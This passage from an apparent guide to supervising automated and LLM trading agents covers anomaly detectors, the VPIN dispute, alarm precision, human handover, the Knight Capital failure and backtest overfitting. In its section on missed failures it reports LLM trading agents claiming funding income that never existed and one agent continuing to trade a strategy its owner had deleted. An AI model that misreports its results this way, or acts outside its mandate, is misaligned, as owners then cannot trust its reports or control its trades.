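Some anomalies consist of readings that are unremarkable alone but strange together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

x is the list of current readings, μ their usual averages, and Σ the same kind of covariance matrix as in the portfolio formula. For two assets with correlation ρ that move a and b standard deviations, it simplifies to:

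D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two assets have a correlation of 0.8 and each moves by 1.5 standard deviations. If both rise, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. If one rises and the other falls, D² is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. With normally distributed returns, D² is at least 2.5 in 29% of checks and at least 22.5 in about one in 77,000. Separate scaled-return detectors for each asset would ignore both cases.

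This measure can also use readings other than prices. It could have caught the combination seen during the Treasury move of October 2014, when volume soared while the amount on offer collapsed. Its weakness is that it relies on a covariance matrix, which for fifty stocks contains 1,275 separate numbers, and errors in those numbers can make ordinary combinations look extreme.

Learned detectors learn what is normal from past data, without a formula for how the readings relate. An isolation forest, for example, picks a random reading, such as the spread, splits the data at a random value, and repeats this until each observation stands alone. Unusual observations need few splits. The score is 2 to the power of −(average number of splits ÷ c), where c is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 observations. A minute of data that takes an average of four splits to isolate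 scores 0.76, while one that takes ten scores about 0.5.

An isolation forest can combine dozens of signals, but its score doesn't show which one was unusual, which is the first thing the person on duty needs to know. There is also little evidence on which detectors help most in the newest systems. Xia and colleagues note that papers on LLM trading agents often specify risk controls but rarely test them separately. It seems wise to start with scaled returns and simple record checks, because anyone can see why they triggered an alarm.

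### VPIN and the 2010 crash

These detectors react to events that have already happened. VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, is the best-known attempt at an earlier warning. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders, and practitioners call such order flow toxic. One-sided buying or selling can be a sign of toxic flow. If market makers respond by leaving the market, liquidity disappears and prices can jump.

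To calculate VPIN, software divides the trading record into buckets of equal volume, typically one fiftieth of an average day, or roughly 40,000 E-mini contracts. It estimates how much of each bucket was buying and how much selling, and averages the imbalance over the last fifty buckets:

VPIN = Σ |V_buy − V_sell| / (n × V)

V is the size of a bucket and n is the number of buckets. A bucket with 26,000 contracts of buying and 14,000 of selling has an imbalance of 12,000 / 40,000, or 0.3. Buckets fill faster in busy markets, so VPIN updates more often. On 6 May 2010 it updated 137 times instead of the usual 50.

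Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who invented VPIN, first applied it to the Flash Crash in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010). They wrote that VPIN had reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund's sell program began. They argued that the crash might not have happened if liquidity providers had stayed in the market, and proposed a tradable VPIN contract to help these providers manage their risk.

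Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010 and found that it reached its record high only after the crash. It had exceeded its pre-crash level on 26 earlier days (4.3%). An owner who set an alarm at that level would have received about one alert a month, with nothing to distinguish the one on 6 May, the day of the crash, from the others.

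Their deeper objection is to how the software classifies trades as buying or selling. Trade records don't show which side started a trade, so the original method used each minute's price change to label all of that minute's volume as one or the other. In Andersen and Bondarenko's example, a bucket of 1,000 contracts fills over six minutes, three labeled as buying and three as selling, and the imbalance is zero. If the same trades all happen within one minute, they get one label and the imbalance is 1, the maximum. During the crash, buckets did fill in under a minute, so VPIN had to rise regardless of who was buying or selling.

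By 2012 VPIN's inventors preferred a method that splits each minute's volume between buying and selling. If the price doesn't change, half counts as buying, and if it rises by one standard deviation, 84% does. With this version, *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) reports an extreme reading at least two hours before the crash. A reading is extreme if it is above the 90th percentile of VPIN's own values, so a tenth of all readings are extreme by definition. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the new version had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days, even more often than the old version.

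The VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, explained 21% of the variation in the size of the next price move, while the new VPIN explained 11%. VPIN's value also depends on where the first bucket starts. Across 400 starting points on 6 May, it differed by up to almost 20% of its median, though none of the versions reached a record before the crash.

In a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) wrote that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, maintained that VPIN adds nothing to volatility forecasts that already include current volume and volatility. The argument has never been settled, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) still describes it as a dispute.

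The inventors' own figures suggest that VPIN is better at measuring volatility than at warning of crashes. They divided its range into bands that each covered 5% of readings. In 52% of the cases where VPIN entered one of the top five bands, the price moved by more than 0.75% before VPIN left that band. The best settings raised this to 79%, but the inventors chose those settings on the same data. A move of 0.75% is also small compared with the 5% drop of 2010. In June 2011 natural gas futures fell 8.1% within seconds, perhaps because of a typing error, while VPIN was low. VPIN is calculated from past trades, so it can't warn of an error that those trades gave no sign of. The inventors had also applied for a patent and disclosed a financial interest in it, which is another reason to seek independent confirmation.

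The critics' test is more useful to an owner than either side's conclusion. Any new alarm should detect anomalies better than volume and volatility do, which every data feed already supplies.

### Why five sigma isn't rare

Thresholds are often set in standard deviations, or sigmas. Under a normal distribution, a fall of more than five sigma has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. A monitor that checks a US stock every minute makes 390 checks a day and 98,280 in a year of 252 trading days, so it should detect such a fall about once in 35 years.

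Real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and Andersen and Bondarenko confirm that one-minute price changes in the E-mini are extremely far from normal. A common alternative is Student's t distribution, whose tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance, a five-sigma fall has a probability of one in 617, about 5,600 times the normal figure. The owner who expected one alarm in 35 years would get 159 a year, or about three a week.

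An alarm meant to go off in one minute out of a thousand needs a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations if returns are normally distributed, and 5.9 if they follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Three is only a plausible choice, and the right number differs between assets. Scaling returns by recent volatility makes the tails thinner, because fat tails come partly from mixing calm and volatile periods, but some extreme moves remain.

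Taking the threshold from the system's own history is safer. To trigger an alarm on 0.1% of minutes, the owner can sort last year's 98,280 scores and set the threshold at the 98th most extreme. This doesn't work for very rare events, because a threshold meant to be crossed in one minute out of 100,000 would depend on a single observation.

A test of a threshold on past data must use only what was known at the time. Xia and colleagues warn that labeling periods as calm or volatile from the full record leaks future information into the test. A detector tuned on a year that includes a crash will look better at predicting that crash than it would have been in real time.

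### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real anomalies are rare. Suppose 20 of the year's 98,280 minutes contain a real anomaly, and the monitor detects 90% of them. Its false alarm rate, the share of normal minutes in which it raises an alarm, is 0.1%. It then raises 18 true alarms and about 98 false ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is 15.5%. In general:

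precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the share of anomalies detected, f is the false alarm rate, and p is the base rate, the share of checks that contain a real anomaly. In the example p is 0.02%, so low that even if the monitor caught all twenty anomalies (d = 100%), precision would rise only to 17%.

The next table repeats the calculation for a higher false alarm rate and for fifty strategies, each with its own monitor and twenty anomalies a year.

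| Setup | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Precision | Alarms per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, 0.1% false alarm rate | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 0.5 |
| One strategy, 1% | 18 | 983 | 1.8% | 4 |
| Fifty strategies, 0.1% | 900 | 4,913 | 15.5% | 23 |
| Fifty strategies, 1% | 900 | 49,130 | 1.8% | 199 |

An alarm every other day is manageable for one strategy, but someone supervising fifty at the same false alarm rate gets 23 a day. People who get that many soon stop reading them closely. If the anomalies are market-wide, the fifty monitors may all be reporting the same twenty events. The supervisor then has to find 18 real events among nearly 5,000 false alarms, so the software should group alarms that arrive together.

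False alarms are a bigger problem in crypto markets because they never close. A monitor that checks one coin every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it raises about ten false alarms a week, three of them while the owner sleeps.

The best way to reduce false alarms is to require a second signal. Suppose two signals each have a false alarm rate of 1% and each detect 90% of anomalies. If their errors are independent, both go off in only 0.01% of normal minutes, or about ten times a year, and in 81% of real anomalies, or about sixteen times a year. The share of alarms that are real rises to 62%. Price moves and spreads usually jump together, so pairing them helps much less. A price move and a mismatch with a second data source are closer to independent, but that pair would miss real crashes, in which both sources show the same fall. Owners therefore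 need different pairs for different kinds of anomaly.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Low precision isn't always a reason to raise the threshold. A smoke detector that is wrong nine times out of ten is still worth having if checking is cheap and fires are expensive. The same reasoning gives a rule for alarms:

alert when P × L > C

The system should alert a person when P × L > C, where P is the probability that a signal reflects a real anomaly, L is the loss a person could still avoid by responding, and C is the cost of a review. If a review costs $50 in staff time and a timely response would save $5,000, the system should alert whenever P is above 1%.

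The average alarm from either one-strategy monitor in the table passes this test, saving $774 at 15.5% precision and $90 at 1.8%. But the choice of threshold depends on the alarms that a looser setting adds. Suppose moving from a 0.1% false alarm rate to 1% catches one more anomaly a year. It also adds 884 false alarms, so the owner pays about $44,000 in reviews to save $5,000. Only one in 885 of the added alarms is real, far below the 1% needed.

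To estimate P, the probability that an alarm is real, an owner can log every alarm, its score, and what it turned out to be. If 3 of 200 past alarms with scores between five and six were real, P is about 1.5% for that range, and the next such alarm is barely worth reviewing. Three cases give only a rough estimate, so the owner should recheck the threshold as the log grows.

L includes only losses that a person could still avoid. In the 2016 sterling crash, L was close to zero for anyone who needed three minutes to respond, however large their loss. Leverage usually raises L, because a quick response may prevent a liquidation. C is higher at night, so a sensible system may use a higher threshold then for the same signal.

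The simple rule also leaves out the harm a person can do after a false alarm. Selling the 5,400 shares in the opening example at a wide spread cost $1,080. If the person on duty makes the same sale after one false alarm in five, each false alarm costs another $216 on average. The rule becomes 5,000 P > 50 + 216 (1 − P), and the minimum probability rises from 1% to 5.1%. Better training would lower it again.

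When a signal falls below the alarm threshold, software can still easily compare a suspicious price with a second source and call a person only if the check fails.

### DXRG's order screen

DXRG tried to predict which of its agents' positions would end in liquidation. Of 6,390 positions, 205 did, a base rate of 3.2%. Barton and colleagues wrote down their question before running the test, which compared a model that used 25 ordinary features with one that also used a small language model's internal representation of the text the agent had seen.

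Each model could flag 10% of the orders, or 639.

| Way of choosing 639 orders | Liquidations caught, out of 205 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 20 | 3.2% |
| Ordinary features | 57 | 8.9% |
| With the language model's representation | 71 | 11.1% |

The better screen did 3.5 times as well as chance but missed 134 liquidations. It improved on the ordinary features only when its input included the order itself, not when the input ended earlier in the text. The system can therefore use the screen to check a written order before sending it, but not to predict that an agent is about to write a bad one.

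DXRG calls the result provisional. The improvement over ordinary features is barely distinguishable from zero, and most of the accounts were paper accounts.

A much simpler rule might have done better. Flagging every position that chased recent price moves at the highest trading-frequency setting, about 11% of all positions, would have caught 128 of the 205 liquidations, or 62%, compared with 35% for the screen. This comparison favors the simple rule because the researchers found the pattern in the same positions used to test it. But the rule is easy to explain, and an owner could start testing it on new trades immediately.

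A rough estimate using the cost rule favors a program that automatically lowers the leverage of flagged orders over a phone call to a human reviewer. On positions that ended in liquidation, DXRG's fixed exit rule would have saved about 7.2% of the position's value, or $360 on a typical $5,000 position. At 11.1% precision, that is about $40 per flagged order, and a person's time could easily cost more.

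### What alarms miss

Slow losses are the most common failure that triggers no alarm. DXRG's second fleet lost heavily overall, but its median position lost only a third of a percent, which is unremarkable in these markets. Suppose the $10 million system normally gains or loses about $100,000 a day, and a fault costs it an average of $5,000 a day. The CUSUM detector described above would take about 620 trading days to raise an alarm, not much sooner than it would raise a false alarm if there were no fault. By then the fault would have cost about $3.1 million.

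A yearly review of profits might not reveal a fault that loses $5,000 a day. The fault would cost about $1.3 million a year, while luck alone moves the yearly result by about $1.6 million. Trading costs vary much less than profits, so if the fault raises those costs, an owner can find it within weeks by comparing the price of each fill with the price the system expected.

Any detector that compares the present only with the recent past will miss gradual drift. If volatility rises by 2% a day, it doubles in 35 trading days, but each day's returns look normal beside the previous week's. The remedy is to compare each day's returns with a fixed period as well, such as the year before the system went live. Drift can also cause false alarms. Andersen and Bondarenko point out that if trading volume grows over the years, VPIN calculated from one-minute data gradually rises, as if the market were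 becoming more turbulent.

Retraining a detector on data from a crisis can cause it to classify similar conditions as normal. Suppose the threshold is always the 98th most extreme score of the past year, and a market crisis then produces 200 minutes with scores more extreme than any before. After the next update, the threshold would be the 98th most extreme of those 200 scores, and the 102 less extreme minutes would no longer raise an alarm. The detector's owner should remove confirmed anomalies from the training data and run the old detector beside the new one for a while. If only the old detector raises an alarm, someone should find out why before retiring it.

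The hardest failures to catch look like normal trading. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 positions that DXRG's agents opened lacked the protective order that should have come with them. The platform had run into a limit on such orders and didn't retry. The positions opened correctly, so a monitor looking for rejected trades would have found none. In one of DXRG's model tests, 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed, but the connection reported them as successful because the error messages arrived inside normal replies. An agent also kept trading on a strategy its owner had deleted, and the orders it placed were valid.

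A monitor can catch some of these cases by checking that every leveraged position has a stop order at the broker and that every trade matches a clause in the current mandate. It has to use the broker's records for this, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Barton and colleagues found agents that reported income from funding payments on a platform that made no such payments.

A person has to review trades that raised no alarm to find harm that nobody has thought to check for. If 5% of a system's trades are bad in some unnoticed way, a random sample of twenty a week has a 64% chance of including at least one, and four weeks of samples have a 98% chance. The reviewer still has to recognize the bad trade, which is easier when they compare it with the mandate.

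## Handing a live problem to a human

When an alarm goes off, someone has to take over a system they haven't been watching. The handover has eight steps. Software detects the problem, puts the system in a safe state, and notifies a person. That person acknowledges the alert, diagnoses the problem, decides what to do, does it, and later authorizes the restart.

### The eight steps

| Step | What the owner chooses in advance | If the step fails or nobody answers |
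|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Which signals raise an alarm | A separate service notices the missing heartbeat and raises its own alarm |
| 2. Enter a safe state | Whether to pause one strategy or the whole account, and whether to cancel open orders | Only the broker's own limits remain |
| 3. Notify | Whom to call, and how | The software tries a second channel, such as a phone call |
| 4. Acknowledge | How long the person has to confirm that they are in charge | After two minutes the software calls a backup, and then a third person |
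| 5. Diagnose | Which checks come first, and who can help | After ten minutes a second person joins, and the pause continues |
| 6. Decide | Which options the person may choose alone | The default in the mandate applies |
| 7. Act | Whether to trade through the system or directly with the broker | If the broker doesn't confirm the action, the person phones its trading desk |
| 8. Authorize the restart | Who may approve it, and under what limits | The system stays off |

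The system should enter its safe state before it calls a human, because the call may go unanswered. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on research needs for military teams that include AI, describes people "on the loop" who aren't expected to step in before the automation makes an error, though they may still be able to switch it off or change how it behaves. If nobody answers, the owner of a paused system misses a few trades, while a system that keeps trading can add to its losses every minute.

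A safe state is one the system can stay in for hours without adding to the damage. For an account without leverage, that usually means sending no new orders and keeping the holdings. A leveraged account can still be liquidated while the system is paused, so its safe state may have to include a small automatic sale.

The pause also has to work without the language model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents and found none that described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. Seven designs came with code, none of which enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The code couldn't place orders either, so anyone who connects it to a brokerage account has to build the stop as well.

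The alert should go to one named person, because members of a group can each assume that someone else will answer. A phone can receive a message while its owner is away from it, so the software should keep calling until someone confirms that they have taken charge.

### Eleven minutes with a faulty system

Suppose a faulty system adds $2 million of exposure (the value of positions that could lose money) every minute. The alert arrives in five seconds, the maximum that EU rules allow trading firms. The person on duty then takes eleven minutes to acknowledge the alert, find the fault and stop the system.

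| Stage | Time taken | Exposure at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Alert arrives | 5 seconds | $0.2 million |
| Person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | $6.2 million |
| Person diagnoses the fault | 6 minutes | $18.2 million |
| Person stops the system | 2 minutes | $22.2 million |

An automatic limit of $1 million would stop the same system in 30 seconds. If prices then moved 3% against the position, the owner would lose $30,000 instead of about $665,000.

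Cutting the alert delay from five seconds to one reduces the exposure by only $133,000. Stopping the system before diagnosing the fault helps far more, because it takes six minutes off the total response time and leaves an exposure of $10.2 million.

The exposure a system can add before a person stops it is the rate at which it can add positions multiplied by the time the person needs. If the owner can tolerate $1 million of exposure and stopping the system takes eleven minutes, relying on a person alone is safe only if the system can't add more than about $90,000 a minute. The order limits suggested earlier for the $10 million account allow 30 orders a minute of up to $20,000 each, or $600,000 a minute, so that account also needs an automatic limit on its total trading.

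### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US stocks. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

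Seven years later Knight prepared SMARS for a new retail trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

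At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS began processing some orders for pre-market trading, an internal system started emailing a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, referring to SMARS and describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had read the first one would have had 89 minutes to find the eighth server, about twice as long as the trading that followed.

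After the open, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for them, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

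As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw the positions building up in the 33 Account, where Knight kept trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but going over it didn't stop any orders. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second.

The screen the staff were watching made the problem harder to understand. It didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high, so its reports were inaccurate. The 33 Account also mixed positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Elsewhere, Knight did automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

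Knight had no procedures to guide staff through an incident like this. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. In one attempt at a fix, the team undid the latest change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That was a reasonable first guess, but Knight tried it with live orders. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders started it there too.

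Other investors lost or made money because of the error. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of that loss. According to an SEC press release (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risk of the orders they send.

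The SEC concluded that either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the incident. It also said technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance would have helped even before staff knew what had caused the fault. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

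### Why people who are rarely called perform poorly

Some of Knight's senior staff were already watching the right screen when the trouble began. Someone who is alerted only twice a month starts from a worse position, and decades of research on automation explain why.

Continuous watching is not a good alternative. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched. In his Clock Test, described in Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move around a plain white surface one step a second and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in twenty minutes. They missed many more skips after the first half hour, but a 30-minute break restored their performance completely.

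The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts that drop in accuracy at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments confirmed the pattern. Some with very complex displays found little or no decline over several hours, but people still missed signals in them.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge concluded from this research that people can't watch for rare faults, so automatic alarms with sound have to. That supports supervision by exception. But she also asked who would notice if the alarm system itself failed. A monitor therefore needs a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running.

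Alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms after too many false ones, can undo that advantage. In many vigilance experiments, people still perceived the signals as well as before but became less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Someone who has found five of the last six alerts false will probably treat the next one as false too. In the Citigroup incident, the monitoring desk passed none of its 284 alerts on.

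A person who answers an alert must first develop what researchers call situation awareness, which means seeing the relevant facts, understanding them, and projecting what happens next. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person alerted during a market anomaly has no such time.

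In experiments with an automated navigation task, people with poor situation awareness also took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. How much control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. A trading system could, for example, ask the portfolio's owner to approve the largest trade each week, which would at least keep them familiar with the holdings.

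Schwarz, writing about automated cars, cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 before they are driving steadily again. Drivers are already in their seats and can see the road, so they can understand their situation faster than someone who has to make sense of fifty stocks and a list of open orders.

People also trust automation too readily. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that people become complacent, checking a system too little, when other work competes for their attention. Supervision by exception creates that condition because it is meant to free people for other work. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept what a computer suggests, or to take the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. A busy person who receives an alert labelled "probable cause: market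 volatility" may not look for a broken data feed.

Skills also fade without practice, which is central to Bainbridge's argument. Designers automate the easy work and leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators get little practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over because something is wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

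Most of this evidence comes from radar rooms, factories, cockpits and cars. In 2022 the National Academies said research was still needed on better ways to keep people aware of what an AI system is doing, and Wang and Saxena tested trading agents without human supervisors. It is therefore unclear how large these effects are when someone supervises an LLM agent. There is little reason to expect them to disappear, since a trading agent also works unattended for long periods and rarely fails.

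### When an automatic response is better

Even a well-prepared person is not a safe alternative to automation. People panic and make confident mistakes under pressure. Knight's technicians made their problem worse, and anyone who sold pounds two minutes into the 2016 crash got a poor price. Casner (2019) writes in *What Do We Tell Drivers* that cockpit automation helped pilots avoid many common crashes but gave rise to new kinds. Slides from NASA make a similar argument, that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. They propose displays that make the automation's behavior visible, to reduce the harm without losing the benefits.

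In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents trading. An automatic halt that froze orders without input from the language model removed the effect when combined with hard loss limits outside the model. The simulation can't show how well such a halt would work on a real exchange, and it included no human supervisors for comparison.

The speed of the failure and the cost of stopping are a better basis for dividing work between the system and a human. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought the process shouldn't be built. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

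Software should pause trading in an unleveraged account because a pause costs little and is easy to reverse. A person is more useful for the decisions that follow, such as judging whether bad news about a company is true or whether a half-finished hedge still makes sense. The case for a pause is weaker when it would leave a large position unprotected. The software can then stop new strategies but finish the hedge within its normal limits.

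### What an alert should show

For the 6% fall in the opening example, a useful alert could look like this:

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| What changed | Price down from $50 to $47 in four minutes; spread up from 2 to 40 cents; second price source agrees |
| Current exposure | 5,400 shares worth $253,800, or 2.5% of the account (limit 4%); no leverage; broker's records match |
| What the system has done | Paused at 2:10; held back three child orders for 600 shares; no open orders |
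| Options | Keep holding; resume with smaller orders; sell slowly. Selling everything at the bid now costs $1,080 more than at the midpoint |
| Time left | No deadline; backup called at 2:12; account stays paused without an answer |

An alert should show the limit next to the exposure, so that staff don't have to know their limits by heart, as Knight's did. Each figure should come from the broker's records and carry a time stamp, since a delayed number can look current.

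The National Academies suggest other things people may need to know about an AI system, including whether its data are valid, how confident it is and what it is about to do. Its next action is especially useful to know when a human is taking over a live problem. If pressing "resume" would make the system immediately sell another $200,000 of stock, the alert should show that before anyone presses it.

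Any suggested cause should come after the measurements, with the evidence for it, so that the person has some chance to disagree. The list of options should be short. Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking about the problem, and respond more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves.

For a leveraged account, the most important line in an alert can be the time left before liquidation. Suppose a trader holds a $30,000 position with $10,000 of their own capital and $20,000 borrowed. The price has fallen 6% in four minutes, and the broker liquidates when the trader's capital drops below 25% of the position's value, which happens after a total fall of 11.1%. At the same pace, the trader has about three and a half minutes left. The estimate is crude because prices don't fall at a steady pace, but the trader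 can see from it that there isn't time to read the news before acting.

The alert should also make a sound that the phone uses for nothing else. According to the National Academies, people detect sounds more reliably than visual signals over long periods, and they do best when both arrive together.

### Rotas, backups and drills

A rota should name one person and one backup for every hour the system trades, including public holidays. If each answers 80% of alerts within two minutes, and their absences are unrelated, at least one of them will answer within two minutes 96% of the time. But two people in the same city are likely to be asleep at the same time, so a backup in another time zone is more useful than one in the same office.

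Whoever is on duty needs the authority to stop the system without asking anyone, a working login and the broker's phone number. The incoming shift needs a short written note listing the holdings, any paused strategies and anything odd, because at Citigroup the monitoring had passed to another desk only minutes before the trader's mistake. If an incident lasts for hours, two people can swap places at the screen every half hour, because Mackworth's participants began to miss more signals after about that long.

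Retail customers rarely have other people to share on-call shifts with. A partner who knows how to press the pause button would help, even without knowing anything about trading. Customers without such a partner should assume that nobody will answer alerts at night. They can reduce their leverage before going to bed and set the system to pause the account until morning after any serious alarm.

Drills keep skills from fading and measure how long people take to respond. The organizer runs a copy of the system on a paper account, creates a fault such as a frozen data feed, calls the person on duty without warning, and times each step. The eleven minutes in the timing example should come from drills like this, with at least one held at night.

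Practice with frequent faults seems to help even when real ones are rare. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who trained with many signals later did better than those who trained with few, regardless of how common signals then were. Practice faults belong in a copy of the trading system. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the live system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so it makes sense to practice general habits, such as stopping first and checking the broker's records, as well as responses to particular errors.

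Drills carry their own risk. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test, and on Monday morning one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate live quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, as SMARS did ten months later. A drill should end with a check that all the test data are gone.

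Few retail customers get any training. Casner complains that driver education for automated cars amounts to extra pages in an owner's manual that hardly anyone reads, and a broker's risk disclosure isn't much better as training. Customers would probably learn more from practicing with the pause button once on a $50 account than from reading the disclosure.

### Restarting the system

The restart rule should be in writing before anything goes wrong, because someone who has just watched an account lose money may be eager to win it back. A reasonable rule has these conditions:

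- The person can explain the cause. After a market anomaly, that means having ruled out a fault by checking prices and records.
- The software's list of orders and holdings matches the broker's, and no old orders are waiting to go out.
- Someone other than the person who made the repair approves the restart.
- The system first calculates its next orders without sending them, and a person reads them.
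- For the first hour, the system trades at a tenth of its normal order size.

The trial calculation can reveal a large, unexpected trade that a technical check would miss because the software is working correctly. If sharp price swings in the morning have doubled the system's volatility estimate, for example, the repaired software may correctly sell half the portfolio. The owner might agree with that sale or prefer to wait a day, but should know about it beforehand.

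Returning to an older version of the software needs the same approval and testing as any other repair, as Knight's seven servers showed. The person making the repair should try it on a copy not connected to the market. An owner who works alone can't get a second approval, but can wait until the next morning and go through the list again.

If nobody can find the cause, the system should stay off. This usually costs little for a strategy with a one-week horizon. A $10 million account with an expected excess return of 4% a year earns about $1,600 per trading day above cash, and a paused account keeps most of that because it still holds its stocks. A strategy that trades on news within seconds loses more by waiting, but it can also do far more damage in the first minute after a restart if the fault is still there.

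## Testing the system and controlling changes

A new system needs much longer testing than a repaired one before it trades at full size. A careful owner tests in six stages because each stage can expose faults that earlier ones miss.

| Stage | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Whether the strategy would have made money after costs | Luck, if the designer tried many versions |
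| Replay of past crashes | How limits, alarms and defaults handle known extremes | Crashes unlike any before |
| Stress test | Whether the software copes with heavy traffic | Whether its decisions are any good |
| Paper trading | Live data, outages and daily routine | Real fills |
| Small live allocation | Fills, fees and the broker's records | Price impact at full size |
| Staged growth | Price impact as orders get larger | Rare events |

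### How a backtest picks a false winner

Historical simulation, or backtesting, runs a strategy on past prices and calculates what it would have earned. It must use the stocks that existed at the time, because a list of today's companies leaves out those that went bankrupt. Even with perfect data, a backtest can mislead because it is easy to repeat.

A strategy's Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45 (one divided by the square root of five). A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and a single test has less than a 1% chance of producing a ratio of 1.1 or higher. But someone who tests many such strategies and keeps the best will almost always get a good result.

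| Strategies tried, none with any skill | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |

At 10% volatility, the best of 100 strategies appears to earn 11% a year above cash, but its expected future return above cash is zero. It would need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 to rule out luck at the usual 5% significance level. These figures assume that the strategies are independent. A hundred variants of one idea count as fewer than 100 independent strategies, though nobody can say exactly how many.

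Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report how many versions of a strategy they tried, so investors can't judge how much of a backtest is luck. They also find that when past price moves influence later ones, the version chosen for its backtest can be expected to lose money rather than just break even.

Software now makes it possible to try more versions of a strategy with little extra effort. According to the CFA Institute opinion post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), the investment firm Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, an AI system that generates, codes and backtests trading ideas on its own. The testing software should therefore log every version automatically, including those quickly abandoned.

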